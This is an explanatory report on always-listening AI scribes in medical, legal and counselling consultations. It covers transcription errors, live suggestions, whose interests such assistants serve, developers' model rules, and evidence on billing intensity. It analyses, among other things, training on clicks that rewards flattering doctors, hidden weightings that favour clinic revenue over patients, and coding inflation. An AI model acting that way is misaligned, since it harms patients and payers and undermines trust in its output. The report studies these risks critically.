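# Always-Listening AI Assistants in Medical, Legal and Counselling Consultations: Whose Interests They Serve

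## What does an always-listening assistant do during a consultation?

An ambient assistant is an AI system that listens to a whole consultation between a professional and the person seeking help, without anyone having to address it. It produces a written record, suggestions for the professional, or both. The most familiar kind is the ambient scribe, which only drafts the record. Medicine has adopted these tools most widely. Many of the same questions arise in law and counselling, where there is less evidence to answer them. Since 2025, the companies that make medical scribes have been adding functions that work during the conversation, such as answering the doctor's questions and suggesting what to raise next.

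### One visit, step by step

Mara Gordon, a family doctor in Camden, New Jersey, described a typical visit in NPR's *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence* (2026). She first asks whether the patient is comfortable with an AI scribe. If the patient agrees, she starts an app on her own smartphone, lays the phone on the desk and looks at the patient instead of a screen during the visit. Afterwards, software transcribes the recording. A large language model, the kind of AI that powers ChatGPT, then turns the transcript into a draft note in the standard format for that sort of visit.

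Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, divides this process into stages and points out that, after the microphone captures the audio, each stage works only from the previous stage's output. A word lost early usually can't be recovered, and an early mistake can carry through to the note, where it will be more fluently worded than it was in the transcript.

**Capture.** The microphone turns sound into an electrical signal, which the phone measures thousands of times a second and stores as numbers. The recording misses anything nobody says aloud, such as when the patient points to where it hurts, or when the doctor sees a rash without describing it or rules out a diagnosis without explaining why. Noise and overlapping voices make the recorded speech less clear. The microphone also picks up unwanted sound. Gordon's phone has pinged with messages from her book club during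 a visit, and she now silences it. Kuhn advises doctors to say their findings and reasoning aloud so that the microphone records them. This changes the visit a little, because the patient hears them too.

**Speech recognition.** Software then estimates which words most probably produced the sound. Several versions may fit the same audio, especially when people talk fast, interrupt each other or use clinical terms, and the software chooses one using patterns from earlier data. Gordon warns that scribes confuse "I do" with "I do not", which could reverse the meaning of a patient's statement about chest pain. Kuhn cites research on home-health visits in which speech recognition transcribed Black patients less accurately than White patients. That research tested speech recognition alone, not complete scribes, so it shows where a disparity could enter a note but not how large it would be in the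 finished note.

**Working out who spoke.** The software groups stretches of speech by voice and assigns each group a role, such as doctor, patient or relative. It can get the words right but attribute them to the wrong person. A doctor's question about chest pain may be recorded as the patient's complaint, or a mother's illness as her daughter's. Abridge's *Now in Practice* (2026), a monthly bulletin from one of the large scribe companies, describes one remedy. Practitioners can record a sample of their own voice once, and the software uses it to attribute their speech in later visits. Because the sample covers only the practitioner, it helps less with telling a patient apart from two relatives in the room.

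**Drafting.** The language model receives the transcript and instructions about the form of the note, then writes the note by predicting likely continuations, condensing and rearranging as it goes. Even with a perfect transcript, this can produce an omission, where the note leaves out something relevant that somebody said, or a fabrication, where it includes something nobody said or did. Kuhn lists further distortions: a symptom the patient denied is recorded as present, a tentative idea is recorded as a finding, or a wrong dose stays in the note although the doctor corrected it a minute later. Gordon gives a subtler case. A patient with metastatic cancer did not believe he had it, despite conversations with her, his oncologist and his surgeon, and the draft note recorded a misdiagnosis. The transcript may well have been accurate, but the note lost the difference between what the patient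 believed and what his doctors knew.

Many systems now also propose billing codes or queue prescriptions and tests for approval. In February 2026, Epic, whose software holds the patient records of a large share of American hospitals, released AI Charting, a built-in feature that drafts the note and queues orders from the conversation. A wrong order, once approved, changes the patient's treatment rather than just misinforming a later reader, as a wrong sentence in the note would. If doctor and patient discuss a drug and decide against it, the software has to detect that decision as well as the name of the drug.

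**Signature.** The practitioner checks the draft and signs it, and is then responsible for its content, whoever or whatever wrote it. This is the last planned safeguard, but a fluent draft that reads like a doctor's own note invites less scrutiny. Omissions are especially hard to catch because nothing in the draft marks them. Eileen Kim, a specialist in clinical informatics at the University of California San Diego, told Gordon that overburdened doctors lack the time to review everything, and that other AI tools then read the flawed notes and spread the errors. Signing the note also doesn't erase the earlier material. Gordon's recordings go to a cloud server, and most scribe companies delete recordings after a set period, but Kuhn warns that recordings, transcripts and drafts can outlast the visit and become relevant in a lawsuit.

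### Four levels of involvement

Products share most of this machinery. They differ in how far its output reaches into the consultation, and it helps to separate four levels.

At the lowest level, **recording only**, the system keeps the audio or a plain transcript, and the practitioner writes the record. A voice recorder left running on a phone does this. The system does not steer the practitioner, but it creates a word-for-word copy of a private conversation.

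The second level is **drafting the record**. Gordon's scribe and most of Epic's AI Charting belong here. The orders that AI Charting queues fit less well because they propose actions, although the software derives them from what the doctor has just said.

At the third level, **answering when asked**, the practitioner decides when to ask a question, and the assistant's answer takes account of the particular patient. Matt Troup of Abridge gave examples in Fierce Healthcare's *Abridge expands clinical decision support solution with UpToDate partnership*, such as asking which antibiotic suits the patient the doctor has just spoken to. The answer draws on the transcript, the draft note and UpToDate, a reference work that many doctors already consult. Microsoft's Dragon Copilot also works at this level. According to Microsoft's *Unify. Simplify. Scale* (2026), practitioners can ask it about patient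 data and medical sources by voice or text, and more than 100,000 clinicians use it.

That changes at the fourth level, **suggesting unasked**. A live suggestion is a prompt that appears to the practitioner during the consultation, based on what people have said or recorded so far. Dragon Copilot suggests more specific diagnosis codes, but only while the doctor reviews the note. Epic's assistant prepares a list of possible topics before the visit, partly from the patient's own exchange with a chatbot (Fierce Healthcare, *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*, 2026). Both are unasked and may influence the doctor, but neither is a live suggestion because neither appears during the conversation.

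Epic wants to go further and make its tool "an active assistant in the room", its vice president of research and development, Corey Miller, told Healthcare Dive. Fierce Healthcare's *HIMSS26* (2026) describes a planned diagnosis check that suggests possible diagnoses and next steps. Pennic (2026), in *Heidi II Launches Autonomous Clinical Agents to Execute 10M Weekly Visit Tasks*, reports that another company, Heidi, launched AI agents in October 2026 that carry out tasks as well as writing notes.

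A single product often spans several levels, depending on which features a hospital switches on, so a patient can learn little from the brand name about what is on the doctor's screen.

### How Abridge moved from notes to suggestions

Abridge is a useful case because it has publicly moved up most of this scale. Kaiser Permanente (2024), an American health system, presented the company's tool purely as help with documentation when it made the tool available across 40 hospitals and more than 600 medical offices. In February 2025, Abridge (2025) added what it called a Contextual Reasoning Engine, which uses earlier visits and the health system's billing guidelines to produce more "billable" notes. That June, Abridge (2025) began a pilot in which medications mentioned during a visit appear in Epic's software, ready for the doctor to order. Days later, when it raised new investment, Abridge (2025)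 described a "new phase" of automating behind-the-scenes work, mostly related to billing. These additions went well beyond note-taking, but doctors saw their results mainly after the conversation had ended.

At the end of March 2026, the company gave all its customers the feature that answers questions, though its later announcements date the launch to April. Troup told Fierce Healthcare that teams were already thinking about how the software might prompt the clinician, for example about a treatment path nobody had considered. On 11 June, Abridge (2026) announced that its product was "evolving from passive documentation to active, in-the-moment support". The platform now suggested topics to discuss, based on the patient's summary and the conversation so far.

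Care Signals, which Abridge introduced in August, is the clearest example of live suggestion among these products. According to its product page, the software compiles a patient's likely conditions before the visit from health records, disease registries and insurers' files. While doctor and patient talk, a display tracks whether they have covered each condition well enough to document it under MEAT, a coding standard that stands for monitoring, evaluation, assessment and treatment. Kaiser Permanente helped design the tool over 15 months, so work began around spring 2025, when Abridge's public announcements were still about notes and orders.

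Becker's *What's new with Kaiser Permanente* reports that the tool cues the physician if an assessment and plan is missing. Trina Davis, a Kaiser family doctor quoted in Abridge's *Context-Aware Clinical Intelligence Available to Every Clinician at Partner Health Systems*, says that it is "not forcing me to do anything". Both accounts can be right, since a doctor is free to ignore the cue, but the cue still brings up something that neither the doctor nor the patient had raised.

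Later the same month Abridge (2026) let partner health systems offer the question-answering agent to every clinician, including those who do not use its scribe. They can query a patient's chart outside a visit, without the assistant listening.

Abridge reports very fast growth. It counted more than 100 health systems in February 2025, more than 150 that June, 250 in spring 2026 and more than 300 by June 2026. It expected to support over 50 million conversations in 2025 and put the annual number above 100 million a year later. In August 2026 it reported that more than half of eligible Abridge clinicians used its decision support each month, and that questions per clinician had tripled in two months. It also said the feature had "expanded to" nearly half a million clinicians, which refers to how many can use it. *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract* (Pennic, 2026) reports that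 the company has since been selected to supply the health service for American veterans.

Figures from outside the company show that access to these tools can far exceed their use. A study reported in TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools* found that 62.6% of American hospitals using Epic had adopted an ambient tool by June 2025, counting those still installing one. Vanderbilt University's *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) reports that Vanderbilt offered a scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians in January 2025. By the end of March, about half of them had tried it, and it had contributed to 20.1% of visit notes. In a study summarised in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time*, only 32% of the clinicians who took up a scribe used it for more than half of their visits.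 Use has probably grown since. None of these figures, including the company's, measures how many visits include a live suggestion.

### What "always listening" means in practice

An always-listening assistant usually listens only during a session. Someone starts the session, and the system takes in everything until someone ends it, without anyone having to say a wake word or dictate. Gordon starts it by tapping an app, and Richard Liu, a hospital doctor in California whom Abridge quotes, holds up a phone and presses a button. The practitioner can also pause the system, and Kuhn recommends doing so when part of a conversation should stay out of it altogether. Unless paused, it picks up a remark about a brother's drinking as well as the blood pressure reading. The brother is a third party, meaning a person the others talk about who is neither practitioner nor client and may never learn of the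 recording.

Some hospital rooms are moving closer to having assistants that literally always listen. Abridge is connecting its software to "smart rooms" from two companies, Artisight and hellocare.ai. UCHealth, a health system installing hellocare's equipment with Abridge's note-taking, expects it to allow "continuous virtual monitoring" of patients. Monitoring can be continuous without continuous note-taking, and Abridge does not specify in its announcement what starts the note-taking in such a room. Anyone who visits may not know when a session has begun, because equipment built into the room, unlike a phone on a desk, gives no visible sign unless its makers add one. Whose consent is needed depends largely on recording law, which varies from place to place.

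### The duties the professions share, and what alignment means

Doctors, lawyers and therapists follow different codes but share some duties. Confidentiality requires the practitioner to keep private what the client tells them, with limited exceptions such as a serious danger to someone's life. Loyalty requires them to put the client's interests ahead of their own and those of whoever pays the bill. They also owe the client independent judgment, which means giving advice that reflects their own honest view of the case and not the influence of an outsider with a stake in it. These duties exist because clients are poorly placed to protect themselves. Clients have to disclose embarrassing or dangerous facts to get help, and often cannot tell good help from bad.

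An ambient assistant affects confidentiality as soon as the microphone is on, because a copy of the conversation usually goes to a company. Privacy law and contracts bind that company, but the practitioner's professional code does not. Higher levels of involvement also affect the practitioner's other duties. A draft note emphasizes some parts of the conversation and omits others, in ways that someone other than the practitioner designed. A live suggestion directly affects the practitioner's judgment while it is still forming.

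In AI research, "alignment" commonly means getting a system to do what its designers or users intend. But a consultation involves several such people, and they want different things. The doctor would like to finish on time and the hospital would like full payment, while the patient may mostly want someone to take a worry seriously. So in this report, an assistant is aligned if its behaviour serves those it ought to serve.

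Alignment is different from accuracy. A scribe that drops the word "not" at random is inaccurate, but nobody in particular gains. When an assistant correctly reminds a doctor that the patient has chronic kidney disease, who gains depends on the situation. If the doctor had forgotten and the disease is getting worse, the patient gains a good deal. If the disease is stable and the patient came in frightened about a lump, the same reminder uses up minutes the patient needed, and may mainly produce a better-documented diagnosis for the payer's file. The reminder is true and looks identical on the screen in both cases. To tell whether the system is aligned, one would have to know which prompts it shows, which it leaves out, and what its makers built it to increase.

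## Whose interests should the assistant serve?

The reminder about kidney disease could help the patient, the doctor or the billing office. Others also have a stake in it, and most of them are never present at the consultation.

| Party | What it wants from the assistant | Where that can part from the client's interest |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Good help, attention to the worry behind the visit, privacy | Clients sometimes want things that won't help, such as antibiotics for a cold |
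| Practitioner | Less typing, fewer mistakes, finishing on time | A useful question may lengthen the visit or expose an earlier mistake |
| Employer | Safe care, full payment, few lawsuits | A record that pays well or stands up in court can come from a poor visit |
| Insurer | Lower costs; for some plans, a full list of diagnoses | The cheaper treatment may be the worse one, and an extra diagnosis may change nothing for the patient |
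| Vendor | Renewed contracts, data to improve the product | The hospital decides on renewal, and the patient has no say |
| Model developer | Wide use of its model, no scandals | It sets general rules for millions of uses and knows little about this one |
| Third parties | Privacy, sometimes protection from the client | A partner may need to know about an infection that the patient wants to keep secret |

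The interests of the client, the practitioner and the institution mostly agree. Hardly anyone benefits from a wrong dose, for example. When their interests conflict, the assistant's makers need some idea of who its principals are, meaning the people or bodies whose instructions or interests it is meant to act on. All three have a serious claim to be principals.

### Serving the client first

Doctors and lawyers are fiduciaries, which means they owe a duty of loyalty to the people they serve. In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) call for a similar duty in software. They call an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimizes conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones visible and gives priority to the user's interests. They doubt that disclosure alone would be enough, because companies would bury the notices in terms of use or show so many that people stopped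 reading them.

They even think software could be more loyal than a human professional, since it presumably has no salary or pride to protect. But the company behind it needs revenue, so they suggest tying that revenue to whether people use the assistant, not to what it does. By that test, a flat monthly fee per doctor is safer than a share of the extra income the assistant's prompts bring in.

Aguirre and colleagues had assistants like Siri and Alexa in mind, which should serve the person speaking to them. In a consultation, the user is the doctor, and the patient didn't choose the product. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, puts the duty on whoever controls the system. The developer has discretion over things that matter greatly to users, who can't protect themselves from its choices and come to rely on it. On Lange's account, the relationship is fiduciary because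 the developer makes an undertaking: it designs the system to present itself as acting for the user, and so invites that reliance.

Lange's argument applies only partly to the patient. The vendor's choices affect her health, and she is even less able than the doctor to check them. But the software doesn't address her, and she relies on the doctor rather than the software. The argument therefore supports a duty to the doctor more readily than one to the patient. The doctor's own duty is probably a better basis for the patient's claim. If a doctor has to put the patient first, a tool that shapes the doctor's judgment shouldn't lead the doctor to put anyone else first.

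An assistant's loyalty to its user can also come at other people's expense. Aguirre and colleagues discuss computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a man who has booked a twentieth-anniversary dinner with his wife for the same time as a dinner with the secretary-general, who is flying in. His loyal assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. They reply that a loyal assistant should reflect its user's own regard for others, perhaps through settings that weigh other people's interests, with a minimum the user can't remove. In a medical consultation, a patient who has seizures might want a certificate saying he is fit to drive. An assistant that served only his wishes would help him hide the seizures.

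A client's best interest is not obvious either. Aguirre and colleagues concede that lawmakers would struggle to define it, especially when a client's own interests conflict. For example, a patient who wants antibiotics for a cold has an interest in getting better and another in having his request respected.

### Serving the practitioner

One view is that the assistant should do what the doctor asks, because the doctor holds the licence, owes the patient professional duties and signs the note. The patient then relies on the doctor's conscience for protection. The doctor also knows things the assistant hasn't heard, such as that the patient's husband died in March, or that the doctor and patient settled a matter by phone last week. An assistant acting on its own idea of the patient's interests would often have less information than the doctor. It might also become a rival adviser, which could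 leave the patient unsure whom to trust.

Unlike a stethoscope, an assistant that makes live suggestions draws the doctor's attention to one subject and away from others, for reasons the doctor can't inspect. Doctors also have their own interests, including finishing work on time and avoiding lawsuits. An assistant that serves those interests makes it easier for doctors to act on them, and the patient may never notice.

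### Serving the institution, within limits

A hospital is also responsible for patients who aren't in the room. It can see, for instance, that one of its clinics prescribes too many antibiotics. This may please the patients who ask for them, but it breeds resistant bacteria that can harm other people. Neither the patient nor the doctor is well placed to correct this, but a hospital-wide prompt might help.

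The danger is that the hospital will use the same power for its own convenience. Medical ethicists have long studied doctors who answer to an institution as well as to a patient, and call the problem **dual loyalty**. The standard examples are prison doctors, military doctors and company doctors who assess whether a worker is fit to return to work.

Medical ethics allows doctors some duties to people other than the patient. For example, doctors have to report certain infections whatever the patient prefers. But such exceptions are supposed to be few and known in advance, and an employer's convenience isn't one of them. A doctor who examines someone on an employer's behalf should say so at the start. It is also common advice that the doctor who treats a worker should not be the one who certifies the worker as fit for work.

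By these standards, a hospital could restrict antibiotics or insist on a safety check, but it couldn't present a prompt meant to raise revenue as a clinical one. The roles are harder to separate in software, because the same box on the screen may show a drug interaction one minute and a missing diagnosis code the next. A doctor reading a prompt may not know who wanted it there, whereas a company doctor knows there are two employers to satisfy.

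The three positions conflict less than they seem to, because the assistant can take instructions from one person while serving another. A surgeon directs a nurse, for example, but both work for the patient. The most defensible arrangement is probably for the patient's interests to determine what the assistant looks for, the practitioner to decide what to do about what it finds, and the institution to set only limits it would be willing to publish. This arrangement does not resolve cases where the practitioner or the institution uses its authority against the patient.

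### What model developers' rules give the patient

A scribe company may build its product on a general model from a larger developer, and some of those developers publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec. The revision of 29 October 2026, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, rests on five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent.

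These rules rank instructions by who gives them. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within what developers allow. A developer is a company that builds on the model. In a consultation, the developer would be the scribe company, which may pass on the hospital's wishes, and the user would be the doctor.

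The patient has no place in the assistant's chain of command. Under the previous version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), quoted text and audio passed to the model as data carry no authority, and a patient's recorded words would normally be data of that kind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared that version with the updated one and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. Treating the patient's words as data makes sense, because otherwise anyone could get a prescription by speaking the right command near the phone.

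The rules give the patient's interests some weight. According to Newsroom America, one of the five values, care, includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant professional norms. Since medicine's norms put the patient first, her interests could enter that way. Under the 2025 version, the model was also supposed to consider third parties' likely goals when interpreting instructions, and to disturb non-users as little as possible. The second instruction was in the section on side effects, a section users could not override. Mowshowitz reports that the revision lets them override it, though this may change little in practice.

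The revised rules are more specific about privacy. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes OpenAI's example of a woman who once told the model that she was pregnant. The model must not reveal this when it later drafts a message to her colleagues. By the same reasoning, an assistant would have to leave a brother's drinking out of a letter to the patient's employer.

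Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules remain defaults that developers and users can change. The 2025 version forbade the model to pursue revenue for OpenAI or other makers of language models, but it included an example in which a shop tells the model to steer customers towards the shop's own products, and the model does so. A clinic that wants its assistant to suggest better-paid billing codes is in much the same position as the shop.

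*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's rules for its model Claude, separates helping people from taking their interests into account. Claude is mainly meant to help its principals, who are Anthropic, the operators who build on Anthropic's models, and the end users. It should also give weight to the interests of other people in a conversation. A patient whose doctor uses the assistant would normally be one of those other people, which is odd because the visit is supposed to be for her. The assistant would treat her as a decent negotiator treats the other side, honestly and considerately but without working for her.

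### A scan the doctor would rather not mention

Suppose a woman sees her doctor about her knee. A year ago, a chest scan showed a small spot on her lung, and the radiologist advised another scan after six months. Her doctor forgot to arrange it. The assistant, which has access to her records, shows the doctor an on-screen reminder that the follow-up scan was missed. The doctor dismisses the reminder and keeps talking about the knee.

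Until the user dismisses the first reminder, OpenAI's rules work in the patient's favour. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wants the model to raise consequences the user may have overlooked. Constantin adds that the model shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear. After the dismissal, the model is supposed to support the user's decision rather than substitute its own. The 2025 version ruled out whistleblowing on the model's own initiative. It also barred a model advising someone about a difficult colleague from ever contacting the colleague itself. OpenAI explains that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would end up judging morality on a very broad scale. Anthropic's rules might favour a second reminder because they give the patient's interests some weight, but they don't make her a principal.

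The doctor may have a good reason for dismissing the prompt. Perhaps the patient had the second scan at another hospital, or the doctor plans to discuss the spot at the end of the visit, when there is time to talk. If the assistant announced the spot, it would sometimes frighten a patient about something already settled. But the doctor may also dismiss the prompt out of embarrassment, and the software receives the same click in either case.

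The problem is worse if the hospital has told the vendor to send missed follow-ups to its lawyers and keep them off doctors' screens. A developer's instruction outranks a user's, so even a conscientious doctor wouldn't see them. Harm minimization, another of the five values, favours showing them to the doctor, because hiding them could foreseeably delay a cancer diagnosis. It isn't clear which would prevail. This would be a difficult case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show the model what to do in difficult cases.

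An assistant built purely for the doctor would show the prompt once and accept the dismissal. One built for the patient could keep the item open until someone records that the scan has happened, that it is no longer needed, or that the patient knows about it and has declined. The doctor would still choose when and how to raise it, but couldn't remove it with a click. The hospital could have a second person check items that stay open too long. This seems better than either silence or an announcement in the room, and it works without the software having to infer the doctor's motives. It leaves open whether the patient should also see the dismissed prompt.

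### Five places where an interest enters

Published rules of conduct cover only part of what an assistant does. Somebody's interest can enter the system in five places.

The **instructions**, the text that the vendor or hospital gives the model before the visit, are the easiest to inspect. If they include looking for chronic conditions that nobody has documented this year, anyone with access can read that and ask why. The **training signal**, the measure of success that the model is trained to increase, is harder to examine because its effects are spread through the whole model.

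**Ranking** sets the order in which prompts appear. It matters because a doctor in mid-conversation can read at most one or two of twenty possible prompts. An **alert threshold** sets how certain or how serious a matter must be before a prompt appears. Suppose a system shows a possible missing diagnosis when it estimates a probability of at least 30%, but a possible drug interaction only at 90%. Even if both estimates are sound, the doctor will see many suggested diagnoses and few interaction warnings.

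Defaults determine what happens when the doctor does nothing. If the software has already ticked a billing code, a tired doctor will probably leave it ticked.

Different parties may control these settings, and Lange argues that each party's duties depend on what it controls. Whoever sets the training objective owes loyalty in choosing it, and whoever controls monitoring and intervention thresholds owes care and good faith. Parties that share control share the duties. Lange also argues that a company can breach these duties without harming anyone. If the vendor owes a patient these duties at all, she could have a complaint about a system that someone had set up to work against her interests, even if her visit went well.

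### Why clicks and edits reward pleasing the doctor

A vendor can cheaply collect data for improving its prompts by recording which ones doctors accept, dismiss or rewrite. Suppose training gives the system one point each time a doctor accepts a prompt. One prompt offers to add a diagnosis the doctor has just mentioned, and doctors accept it 70% of the time. Another suggests asking an exhausted patient about alcohol, and doctors accept it 20% of the time because it means five awkward minutes. Training will favour the diagnosis prompt because it earns more points on average.

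Suppose that asking about alcohol changes the treatment of one in four patients asked, while the extra diagnosis changes nobody's. For every hundred times the system shows each prompt, the question about alcohol helps five patients and the diagnosis helps none. The score doesn't include this benefit, which may appear months later in another clinic, and the patient has no button to press to record it.

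Edits have a similar weakness. When a doctor rewrites a sentence, the system gets evidence that something was wrong with it, but if the draft omits a remark about chest pain and the doctor signs without noticing, the system gets the same signal as for a perfect note. The same happens if the draft credits the doctor with a thorough discussion that lasted ten seconds, because the doctor has little reason to correct it and the patient, who might object, doesn't edit the note.

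Lange cites research finding that chatbots trained on human approval systematically flatter their users, and argues that using satisfaction scores in training can create a conflict of loyalty. That research concerns chatbots talking to their own users, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a consultation. Doctors are trained to reject bad advice, and most want their patients to do well, so their clicks are useful evidence of accuracy. The clicks are least informative when the doctor's convenience conflicts with the patient's interest, which is also when it matters most whom the system serves. The bias can also reinforce itself, because the system collects no more clicks on a prompt it has stopped showing.

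OpenAI's rules offer only a partial defence. KIberblick notes that, under these rules, preferences inferred from context must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. If a hospital has told the system to show reminders about alcohol, the system shouldn't stop showing them because a doctor keeps dismissing them. But this rule helps only if someone has given that instruction, and OpenAI's rules don't bind a scribe company that trains its own model.

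### One slot on the screen

A small calculation shows how much can depend on a setting nobody sees. Suppose there is room for one prompt. Prompt A, to ask about the patient's dizziness, is worth 8 to the patient and 1 to the clinic. Prompt B, to document a stable condition, is worth 0 to the patient and 6 to the clinic. The system gives the patient's benefit a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and the clinic's benefit the remaining 1 − *w*:

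- A scores 8*w* + 1(1 − *w*) = 1 + 7*w*
- B scores 0*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6 − 6*w*

A scores higher than B when 13*w* is more than 5, which means *w* is above 5/13, or about 0.38. Below that, the system shows B. With equal weights (*w* = 0.5), A leads by 4.5 to 3. At *w* = 0.3, B leads by 4.2 to 3.1, and the patient loses something worth 8 so that the clinic gains 5.

Equal weights don't guarantee a fair result either. The clinic's benefit is often easier to estimate because a payment is a known amount. If the system underestimates the patient's benefit from A as 4 instead of 8, A scores only 1 + 3*w*, and the system shows A only if *w* exceeds 5/9, about 0.56. With equal weights it would show B, even though nobody had decided to favour the clinic.

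The minimum weight that Aguirre and colleagues propose for other people's interests could be reversed to protect the patient. But it would mean little without fixed units, because doubling every figure for the clinic affects the choice in the same way as halving every figure for the patient. A stricter rule would rank prompts by their benefit to the patient alone and use the clinic's interest only to settle ties. Prompt A would then appear however much the clinic stood to gain from prompt B.

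Nobody in the room can see *w*. The doctor sees an accurate, reasonable prompt but not the one it displaced, and the patient usually sees neither. If the system learned its priorities from clicks, *w* may not appear anywhere in the code, and even the vendor's engineers would have to infer it from which prompts the system shows.

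## Whose interests do deployed systems serve in practice?

Patients can't see how much the clinic's income influences an assistant's output. But American practices send insurers a coded claim for almost every visit, so researchers can check whether the claims changed after practices started using assistants. Most of the researchers who have checked have a stake in the result.

### How words in a note become money

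American doctors bill an ordinary office visit under one of a handful of codes. For patients the practice already knows, these run from 99211, the simplest, to 99215, the most complex. Since 2021 the level has depended either on the doctor's total time or on how difficult the medical decisions were. If a doctor renews tablets for a woman with well-controlled blood pressure, the visit is normally a 99213. If the doctor also deals with her stable diabetes, and the note shows it, the visit becomes a 99214. If the higher code pays $30 more, a doctor with 3,000 visits a year who moves one in ten up a level brings in another $9,000.

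An assistant makes the record more accurate when it notes a two-minute discussion of diabetes. But if the doctor only mentioned diabetes in passing and the assistant writes "diabetes, stable, continue treatment", it raises the bill for nothing, and the insurer receives the same code in both cases.

Risk adjustment bases payment on the patient rather than the visit. Under Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers a fixed sum for each older member, and pays more for members with serious diagnoses on record. These diagnoses must be recorded again each year at a face-to-face visit. Many insurers share this money with medical groups, so the doctor's employer may gain as well. Similarly, for hospital stays, the insurer pays a set price for each type of admission, and a secondary diagnosis that counts as a complication moves the patient into a higher-priced tier.

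Coding intensity is how severe or complex the codes make a visit or patient appear. It can rise because records have improved, because patients are sicker, or because of upcoding, which means billing for more than the patient's condition or care justifies.

### Six health systems that bought scribes

The study that bears most directly on consultations is Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*. Trilliant advises hospitals, insurers and drug makers, so it has customers on every side of the dispute. It used national claims data to count how many outpatient visits were billed at the two highest levels by six large health systems that had publicly announced their use of ambient scribes.

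| Health system | New patients, 2018 to 2024 | Established patients, 2018 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 51.3% to 64.8% | 59.8% to 67.2% |
| B | 42.9% to 57.6% | 40.9% to 52.7% |
| C | 60.5% to 80.0% | 65.3% to 72.9% |
| D | 44.5% to 63.7% | 50.4% to 60.2% |
| E | 47.5% to 67.0% | 56.6% to 64.6% |
| F | 43.7% to 60.2% | 47.8% to 57.7% |

Trilliant summarises the rise as 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 for established ones. The shift is large, but the study can't show how much of it the scribes caused, because it has no comparison group of systems without scribes, adoption rose sharply only near the end of the period, and the 2021 change in the coding rules falls in the middle. An earlier Trilliant analysis also found the same drift nationwide, with code 99214 rising from 38.5% to 45.0% of visits in physicians' offices between 2018 and 2023.

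Among established patients, the rise was largest for visits mainly for a "factor influencing health status", a category that includes check-ups and screening. The high-level share for these visits rose from 46.6% to 62.9% between 2021 and 2024, while the share for ear disease barely changed.

That pattern fits a worry Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota raised in NIHCM's *Exclusive Interview with the Researcher*. A scribe might turn a preventive visit, which most American insurance covers in full, into a visit about a medical problem, and the patient may find out only when the bill comes. Neprash and Paige Nong made a broader argument about incentives in *JAMA Health Forum* in January 2026, without new billing data. They point out that most scribes now come with billing tools and that vendors advertise higher-level billing. Their funder, the NIHCM Foundation, has close ties to health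 insurers.

### The insurers' case

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of 34 insurers that covers about a third of Americans, has made the sharpest accusation. Its March 2026 analysis, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), examined claims for hospital stays from April 2022 to March 2025. The share of admissions coded as complex rose 13 points, from 46.8% to 59.8%, in the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth, and 4.2 points in the rest.

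Wennberg and colleagues then checked whether treatment had changed to match, using anaemia after childbirth as the test. Heavy bleeding can cause it, and some patients need a transfusion. In the hospitals where the diagnosis grew most, it rose from 4.0% to 12.3% of maternity admissions, while transfusions rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. They call the transfusion rate relatively flat, though it rose by half from a tiny base while the diagnosis tripled. These hospitals also started well below the others, which went from 7.9% to 8.2%, so part of the rise may be catching up, but that doesn't explain why they finished four points higher.

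One Blue Cross insurer went further and audited charts at a hospital system among the largest outliers in the country. The diagnosis had risen there from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity admissions in two years. Fewer than a fifth of the audited cases met the clinical criteria for it. This is the best evidence of inflated coding in the dispute, although it comes from one extreme outlier and the insurer's own specialist helped judge the charts.

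The analysis doesn't establish what part AI played, because Wennberg and colleagues did not measure which hospitals used it. They infer its role from timing, and list press releases in which vendors and hospitals announced new tools. An analyst quoted in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* reasons the same way, arguing that codes jumped without a similar jump in care at about the time scribes were arriving.

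Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher* divides the $2.3 billion that made headlines into $663 million for hospital stays and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care that "may be tied to" AI-enabled coding. Both are national projections, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *BCBS study*. The estimate for the anaemia code alone was $22 million. To estimate how much coding added to spending on hospital stays, Wennberg and colleagues compared actual spending with what it would have been if the mix of complex and simple admissions had stayed as it was in 2022–2023. This method attributes any real increase in illness to coding. It also includes a rise in hospital coding that predates these tools, which the studies they cite found from 2012 onwards.

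A second Blue Cross analysis, in September 2026, put the cost at about $942 million over two years, again without a matching rise in treatment, according to LaPointe (2026) in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*. The estimate runs through 2025, according to Emerson (2026) in *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war*. The two analyses cover overlapping periods, so adding their totals could count some costs twice. Vendors replied that their tools correct years of thin documentation and that the billing system is at fault.

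### Was it the scribe or the coding software?

These studies often group ambient scribes with coding software, although a hospital can buy either one alone. Coding software scans the whole record, including laboratory results, and suggests additional diagnoses to bill for.

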